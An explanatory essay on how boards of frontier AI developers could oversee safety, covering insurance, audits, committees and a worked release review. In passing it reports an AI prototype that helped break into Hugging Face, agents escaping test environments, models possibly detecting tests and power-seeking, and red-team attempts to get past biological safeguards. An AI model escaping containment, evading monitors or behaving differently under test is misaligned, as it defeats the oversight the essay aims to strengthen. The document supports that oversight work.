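An insurance price can be useful to a board because it comes from an outsider who loses money if the estimate is wrong. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sets out conditions for insuring a risk, including that losses are random, that insurers can estimate their probability and size, and that the largest possible loss is limited. A network break-in at one retailer roughly meets these conditions, but an AI catastrophe does not.

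Anthropic warned in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Insurers are also withdrawing coverage for more ordinary AI losses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage caused by AI.

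*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is more optimistic about insurance, although it accepts that insurers would struggle to price the risk of a particular developer's technology. Insurers could still base premiums on easily checked facts, such as company size, and refuse cover to developers without certain safeguards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which may partly explain the optimism. A premium based mainly on size might discourage a developer from releasing models too widely, but directors could not use it to judge whether their own controls work.

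Trout also notes that almost all the relevant expertise is inside the AI industry. A retailer can recruit a bank's former CISO, who has no stake in the retailer's past decisions. An AI developer looking for an expert director will often have to choose between its own former employees, such as Christiano at OpenAI, and people from its competitors. They can be excellent directors, but they are more likely than the bank's former CISO to have former colleagues or shares at one of the companies involved.

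### Less time to react

Directors may also have little time to learn. Christiano expects full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years, and writes that OpenAI has predicted it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. Six months of automated research might then bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. Boards of large US companies meet three or four times in six months, on average.

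### Who bears the harm

A cyber breach mostly hurts the company and its customers. It can also hurt others, such as the millions of non-customers whose data Equifax held. But a board that protects shareholders from the cost of a breach will usually protect other people's data too.

The worst AI harms would mostly fall on outsiders. A post by the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties who have no choice in the matter bear most of the risk.

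Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the early release is bad for society. But shareholders cannot lose more than the $1 trillion the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $10 billion and they come out ahead. These numbers are invented, and the problem is less severe if smaller accidents are more likely, because a large developer could pay for those in full.

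A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it might do. Its directors could be independent, well informed and loyal to shareholders and still approve an AI release that risks such harm, because shareholders would not bear all the losses. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters is one way to address this problem, and a stronger one than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests.

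Developers' liability costs may be limited in other ways too. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that when California passed SB 53, it dropped the focus on liability found in an earlier AI bill. Even strict liability would not solve everything. According to the Institute for Law & AI post, safety research is a public good, meaning a company that pays for it cannot keep all the benefits. If one developer finds a better way to detect deception, its competitors can use the method too, so each developer has a reason to let the others fund the research.

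### Safety can delay the product

Security protects what a company sells, so a chief information security officer (CISO) can justify the budget financially. For example, an AI developer that secures its model weights keeps competitors from getting them. A head of safety, however, may have to ask the company to hold back a finished model. A CISO can also ask for a delay, so the difference is one of degree. But fixing a login page takes days, while making a model safe enough to release could take months, and there may be no known way to do it.

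Competition makes such delays more damaging to developers. Trout describes AI developers as being in an existential race for market share, which pushes them to spend too little on care and release products too quickly. Still, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI. The call is consistent with the delay, since a developer loses less by waiting if its competitors have to wait too.

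### Why counting incidents will not work

In cyber security, researchers can try to compare breach rates at companies with and without a particular board practice, but this approach would not work for frontier AI developers.

Suppose that 4% of developers without a board safety committee have a serious incident each year, compared with 3% of those with one. That would be a worthwhile improvement, as it prevents a quarter of incidents. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting it (the study's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if committees make no difference. The usual formula gives the number of company-years needed in each group:

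(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 5,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the researcher hopes to find.

The study would need about 10,600 company-years of data across the two groups. Six developers produce six company-years a year, so it would take over 1,700 years. Frank's study of cyber breaches had more than 70,000 company-years but still could not settle whether committees help, because of problems such as reverse causality.

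Even a much larger effect would take many years to detect. If half of all developers had a serious incident every year and a committee cut that to a quarter, the study would need about 55 company-years in each group, or roughly 18 years of data. AI models will be very different by then. The six signatories of the accord also plan to set up their committees at about the same time, which would leave no comparison group.

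### Near misses and tests of controls

Boards of AI developers therefore have to rely on evidence that accumulates faster. One source is near misses, where something goes wrong without doing serious harm. If an agent gets out of its test environment and staff stop it before it reaches another company, directors can learn almost as much as from a real break-in.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that companies and insurers pool data on incidents and near misses in a standard format. Its precedent is a project that used insurers' malpractice claim records to develop new safety measures for anaesthetists, which also lowered their premiums. But anaesthetists do much the same job in thousands of hospitals, while AI developers are few and their models change every few months, so past AI incidents may become irrelevant sooner.

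The number of near misses is a poor measure of safety because, like the number of reported breaches, it goes up when a company looks harder. A board would learn more from how quickly staff noticed each near miss, who stopped it, and whether the same thing happened again.

A company can run as many tests of its controls as it likes. Suppose an outside evaluator stages escapes from a developer's test environment, and the monitoring catches 60% of them. The developer then improves the monitoring, hoping to catch 80%. To detect that improvement by the same statistical standards as before, the evaluator needs about 80 staged escapes before the change and 80 after it, which might take a few weeks instead of centuries.

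Such tests cover only the kinds of escape that somebody thought to stage, and a more capable model might find another way out. Good results also do not guarantee that real incidents will become rarer. But a board that knows its alarm misses four escapes in ten has a specific problem to fix.

### Was cyber risk any easier at first?

Cyber risk was also poorly understood when boards began overseeing it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers in the 2010s were nervous about cyber cover because they could not assess the risk. Their caution helped make it standard practice to use safeguards such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. On this view, boards should start overseeing AI safety now and expect measurements of its risks to improve.

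The later record of cyber insurance gives this argument some support, because insurers learned to price a risk that had once alarmed them. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. Trout reports that US cyber insurers nevertheless paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, below the 40% to 60% that insurers typically aim for. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and then returned to earlier levels.

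However, Trout's figures show only that insurers priced cover about right overall, not that they could tell a safe company from a careless one. Insurers also stayed profitable partly by excluding or limiting cover for catastrophes, the cyber losses most like the worst AI risks.

Learning about cyber risk also depended on breaches at thousands of companies, most of which survived. AI developers may be able to learn about theft of model weights and some kinds of misuse in a similar way, because these resemble existing crimes. Break-ins by AI models are newer, but the cases in 2026 did limited damage and taught developers a good deal. But waiting for examples is not a safe way to learn about permanent loss of control over AI.

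The COVID-19 pandemic is a more useful comparison for the risk of loss of control. Trout finds that life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for pandemics, while property insurers suffered heavy losses because they had not realised they were exposed. Boards that plan for loss of control may also do better than those that ignore it. But life insurers could draw on data from earlier epidemics, and AI developers have no equivalent data.

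## Which board practices carry over to AI developers

All four board practices could help an AI developer, but each would need to change. A committee has to be able to stop a release, and an expert director needs colleagues who can disagree with them. Bad news has to reach directors within days. Auditors can check a developer's monitoring and whether it keeps its promises, but they cannot certify that a model is safe. Nobody has measured whether these practices reduce harm at AI developers, so the case for them relies on experience in cyber security and banking, the incidents of 2026, and a good deal of reasoning.

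### Early proposals

Researchers suggested most of these practices before developers adopted any of them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) recommended the three lines model to AI companies, with research leads and product managers as the first line, risk and legal staff as the second, and internal audit as the third. Most big technology companies already had internal auditors, but those auditors often neglected the harm AI could do to society. Smaller developers such as OpenAI usually had no internal auditors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) focused on the third line because developers did not seem to have anyone whose job was to check whether their risk management worked.

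In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed the three lines model, but Schuett acknowledged finding no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk.

Other experts also supported these ideas. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what developers should do. Fifty-one responded, about half of them from AI developers.

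| Practice | Agreed | Disagreed | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of powerful models before release | 98.0% | 2.0% | 51 |
| Outside audits of how the company is governed | 86.5% | 2.7% | 37 |
| Internal audit team that reports to the board | 86.3% | 5.9% | 51 |
| Board risk committee | 81.1% | 5.4% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | 2.6% | 38 |
| Average for all 50 practices | 85.2% | 4.6% | |

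The respondents agreed with almost every practice in the survey, so their support for board committees and internal audit is weaker evidence than it looks. Internal audit scored about average, and board risk committees scored slightly below that. Nobody had to choose between practices or consider what they cost, and the median respondent spent 11 minutes on the survey. The researchers also chose the sample themselves. The results show that few of these experts objected to board committees, but give a company little help in deciding what to do first.

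The statement that developers should treat internal use of a model like a public release ranked 45th out of 50 by average score, although 78% of those who answered agreed with it. Three years later, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release helped break into Hugging Face, which makes the idea look better now.

Developers have since adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI has a board safety committee, the EU's code of practice describes an arrangement close to Schuett's, and the six signatories of the White House Accord have promised committees of their own. But Schuett wanted an audit team independent of senior management, while the accord's internal team can work for the executives who build the models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that assurance at AI developers still consisted mostly of technical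 tests and security certificates, with little evidence that it covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

### A committee that can stop a release

Banks that had to create a risk committee did not become measurably safer, and we cannot tell from the cyber studies whether committees prevent breaches. An AI developer should therefore expect little benefit from a committee that only receives reports and cannot block decisions.

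A board's power to say no probably matters more at an AI developer than at a retailer. A retailer's security depends on thousands of small jobs, such as installing patches, and directors cannot sensibly approve each one. An AI developer makes a few large decisions, such as whether to start a training run, let its staff use a new model or sell that model to the public. Directors can review those one at a time. Some are also hard to undo. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.

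Suppose an evaluator tells a committee on Monday that a model's safeguards often fail, and the company plans to release the model on Thursday. A committee that only receives reports can ask for a repair plan, but the release may go ahead before the repair is done. If the release needs the committee's approval, managers have to finish the repair first, and they have a reason to bring the evaluator in earlier next time.

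Directors with the right to approve releases may be slow to admit that one they approved was a mistake. They may also be reluctant to use that right if it only lets them block a launch completely. A committee would find it easier to act if it could also delay a release by two weeks, limit it to a few customers or require more monitoring. At OpenAI, the committee's delays stood, but the old board's dismissal of Altman was reversed.

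The committee's power should also cover training and internal use, because the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in involved no release.

It is harder for a safety committee to be independent when its members also sit on the commercial board, as most of OpenAI's do. Those members see more of the company's information, but they also have to satisfy investors. OpenAI could let the two members who sit only on the foundation's board delay a release for two weeks without anyone else's agreement. The full committee would still make the final decision, but it would have time to consider their objections first.

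At a company with a single board, every committee member also oversees the business. The company can pay committee members in cash instead of shares, so that delaying a release does not cost them money, and avoid choosing people whose own companies depend on its products. They would still have some loyalty to the company, but fewer personal reasons to approve a release.

### Expert directors

The statistics on directors with cyber security expertise are too fragile to rely on, though interviews suggest that these directors ask better questions and notice more. Appointing expert directors seems more important for AI than for cyber security, because test results are harder to interpret than figures on software patching.

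Few people have that knowledge, but a large developer does not need many of them. If each of the six signatories wanted two experts on its committee, they would need 12 people in total. Universities, nonprofits and governments employ some plausible candidates, and OpenAI has already recruited a machine learning professor and an alignment researcher.

When a developer recruits directors who understand AI, conflicts of interest are a bigger problem than the number of candidates. Many candidates have worked for the developer or a competitor, and even a professor may depend on the developer for research money or early access to its models. The developer can deal with much of this by making new directors sell their shares, publishing their other ties and keeping them out of decisions about their own past work. If it ruled out everyone who had ever worked with a frontier developer, it would lose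 many of the people who understand the models best.

Some directors without security expertise feared that the rest of a board would leave everything to its expert. The evidence for this is thin. In *Inexpert Supervision*, one director who had served with a cyber expert said that everyone took part and that the board did not rely on the expert for questions. But the same director saw no difference between the expert's questions and anyone else's, which could also mean the director could not tell good questions from ordinary ones.

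Deferring to experts could do more harm at an AI developer because experts disagree about basic matters, including how likely people are to lose control of AI. A board with only one expert may adopt that person's estimate. A second expert with a different background would make the disagreement visible. The committee could also ask members to write down their provisional decision and reasons before the experts speak. A former finance chief who has already written "I don't see why we skipped this test" is less likely to drop the question.

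### Bad news without the chief executive

Few studies have tested whether a security chief's reporting line affects breaches, but security chiefs consider filtered reports a common problem. A head of safety is also tempted to filter reports, perhaps more so when hundreds of colleagues are waiting for a launch.

The committee should hear from at least two people inside the company without the chief executive present. Schuett distinguishes between a chief risk officer, who reports how large the risks are, and a head of internal audit, who tells the board how far to trust those reports. At an AI developer, the head of safety could serve as the chief risk officer. If the head of safety reports that a model passed its hacking tests, the head of internal audit might add that the people who built the model also chose the tests.

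These private meetings should happen every time, whether or not anyone asks for one. If the head of safety has to request a meeting, the chief executive will know that something is wrong and who is complaining. The committee should also have to approve any decision to dismiss the head of safety or cut their pay, as boards do for heads of internal audit under the Institute of Internal Auditors' guidance. Without that protection, the head of safety may still hold back in private.

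Private meetings do not help junior staff, who are often the first to see a problem. California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports to directors, but these could easily have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. An urgent report should therefore go to the committee's chair the same day.

Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. For example, an engineer might think that a model is starting to seek power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal auditors do not answer to the research lead, and because they work inside the company, the engineer can show them details that would be dangerous to publish. The auditors could then examine the records and report their findings to the board. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal auditors.

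Senior managers sometimes gain informal influence over internal auditors, so staff need a second route to the committee. They could write directly to its chair or to a lawyer whom the committee employs. The committee could also review the dismissal of anyone who had raised a safety concern in the previous year, hearing from both sides before the dismissal takes effect. Some people might file weak complaints to protect their jobs. That risk seems acceptable, since the committee would only review these dismissals, and a company with good reasons could show them to somebody independent.

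### What an auditor can certify

Independent assurance has the most encouraging record of the four practices, though the evidence comes only from case studies. Auditors found Equifax's patching problems, and METR corrected Anthropic's risk report, but Capital One's auditors missed many weaknesses.

An auditor normally compares what a company does with a standard. Nobody has agreed on a standard for how safe a frontier model must be, but an auditor can still check narrower claims:

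| Claim | Can an auditor certify it now? |
|---|---|
| The company ran every test it promised on the version it plans to release | Yes, from its records |
| The monitor caught 52 of 60 staged escapes | Yes, for the kinds of escape in the test |
| No single employee can copy the weights | Yes, mostly, by trying to copy them |
| The tests would reveal a dangerous ability if the model had one | Only as an opinion, with reasons |
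| The model is safe | No |

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine the model's abilities and safeguards. They give the most direct evidence of danger but are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. System-level audits cover the controls around the model, such as access limits, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits cover who makes decisions and how concerns reach them. The last two kinds of audit change more slowly and can use established audit skills.

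This helps boards because OpenAI's failures of monitoring and communication before the Hugging Face break-in were at those two levels. An auditor could look for both kinds of problem without knowing how to measure deception in a model. A developer that waits for a complete science of AI safety before hiring auditors would miss these easier checks.

Annual audits would be too infrequent for some subjects. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly report could be three models behind. They recommend different schedules for different subjects. For example, a company might audit its governance annually and its monitoring quarterly, and have an independent reviewer check the tests of every major model.

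They also favour a mixed team, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. Insiders can see secret technical material with less risk of a leak, while outsiders are harder for managers to influence. Schuett warns that audits could delay a release by weeks or months if they uncover flawed tests, though a delay for that reason would show that the audit had worked.

Commercial standards are starting to appear. Desai describes a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that combines a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is a sensible model, but certifying an agent is a smaller job than judging how a developer controls its most capable models.

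Desai also raises the problem of a developer pressuring an evaluator to narrow the scope after the evaluator finds a serious weakness. A committee that receives both the draft and final reports could compare them and ask about anything removed.

### False comfort

A committee could make people less careful. Researchers may assume that the safety team will catch their mistakes, the safety team may rely on the auditors, and the directors may rely on all of them. Schuett quotes a common criticism of the three lines model: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The public may also worry less, and Congress may see less need for a law.

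This objection is hard to dismiss because many of the cyber directors interviewed sincerely believed in oversight that experts considered symbolic. One answer is that responsibility can be just as unclear without a committee, and a named committee at least gives outsiders someone to question.

That answer works only if outsiders can find out what the committee does. A developer could publish how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed or restricted, and how many serious audit findings are more than 90 days overdue. Publishing these numbers would reveal few secrets. If a committee reviewed ten models in a year and changed nothing, the models might all have been ready, but directors and the public should want to know more.

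The objection is right about committees that only receive reports and publish nothing. An AI developer might be better off without such a committee, because everybody would then know that nobody independent was checking.

### Founders who control the votes

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls most of them at SpaceX. A committee that either of them can replace cannot bind them for long, however good its members are. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discusses a version of this problem with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who has studied unequal voting rights. They ask what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

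The objection is mostly correct for a purely voluntary committee. The strongest limits on management come from someone outside the company, as with Meta's privacy settlement and OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. A founder who wants a credible safety committee could accept a similar agreement, or put the committee's powers in the company's SB 53 framework so that ignoring them would break the law. The company could change the framework later, but the change would be public.

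A committee can help even when it cannot overrule the founder. A good committee may alert the founder to a problem lower in the company that managers have played down. Its members can also resign together and explain why. That would not stop a determined founder from releasing a model, but customers, regulators and staff would hear about the dispute while they could still respond.

### An agenda for a model release

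Suppose a developer wants to release a new model on 15 March. The model is very good at writing software, so the company is worried about hacking as well as biological weapons. The committee's four members are a machine learning professor, a former bank CISO, a former drug regulator and a former finance chief. They meet on 8 March, a week after receiving the papers.

A consultant in *Inexpert Supervision* argued that anyone can look up a good first question, and that expertise shows in the follow-up questions. The two experts therefore help write follow-up questions in advance so that the other members can ask them too.

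| Item | First question | Follow-up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version (10 minutes) | Did you test the model you plan to release? | What has changed since the last test? | Change log, checked by internal audit |
| Dangerous abilities (30 minutes) | Did the model reach any of our thresholds? | Which planned tests did you not run? Could the model tell that it was in a test? | Full list of planned tests, with results and gaps |
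| Safeguards (20 minutes) | How often did they fail? | Who attacked them, and how many times did they try? | Outside evaluator's report |
| Internal use (15 minutes) | Has the model done anything without permission? | What share of its activity did you monitor? | List of alerts, including those that staff dismissed |
| Overdue repairs (10 minutes) | Which serious findings are still open? | Who tested the repairs you call finished? | Internal audit's list |
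| Withdrawal (10 minutes) | Who can switch the model off? | How long did it take in the last rehearsal? | Record of the rehearsal |
| Private sessions (30 minutes) | Would you release this model? | Did anyone ask you to change your report? | The head of safety, the head of internal audit and the evaluator, each alone |
| Decision (25 minutes) | Do we approve? | What would change our minds? | Written reasons, including any dissent |

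The meeting takes two and a half hours. With a major release every 110 days, that comes to about eight hours a year, plus the reading. A board that discussed cyber risk for half an hour at each of its meetings would spend less than half that time on it in a year.

Before the tests, the committee and management agreed that no more than 1% of attempts to get past the biological safeguards should succeed. They also agreed that the company would repeat any test affected by a later change to the model.

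The head of research says that the company has tested the model thoroughly. But according to the change log, engineers trained the model further on 24 February, four days after the hacking tests, to improve its coding, so those test results are for an older version. The head of safety then reports that the model reached none of the biological thresholds. The former finance chief asks the follow-up question and learns that the team ran only 37 of the 40 planned tests because an outside laboratory was busy.

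The evaluator made 200 attempts to get past the biological safeguards, and six succeeded. Managers say they have blocked all six methods and that the 3% failure rate was bad luck. The professor points out that if the true rate were 1%, six or more successes would happen less than 2% of the time. Blocking the six known methods also does not show that the safeguards would stop others.

The professor then asks for a larger test. Even if none of the 200 attempts had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been about 1.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 attempts without a success, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is just under 0.05. This holds only if real attackers are no better than the evaluator, so the committee also asks who will carry out the attacks.

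In the private session, the evaluator says a manager asked to leave one type of attack out of the test because there was no time to fix the weakness before the launch. The head of safety would prefer to wait.

A committee that asked only the first questions would have heard that the company had tested the model, found nothing alarming in biology and fixed six gaps. It would probably have approved the release. This committee withholds approval until the company repeats the hacking tests on the final version, runs the three missing biological tests and repairs the safeguards. The evaluator must then attempt 300 more attacks, including the type the manager wanted to leave out.

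On 2 April, the evaluator reports that none of the 300 attempts succeeded. The other results are below the company's thresholds, and internal audit confirms that they come from the version the company plans to release. The committee approves the release, and the model goes on sale on 5 April, three weeks late.
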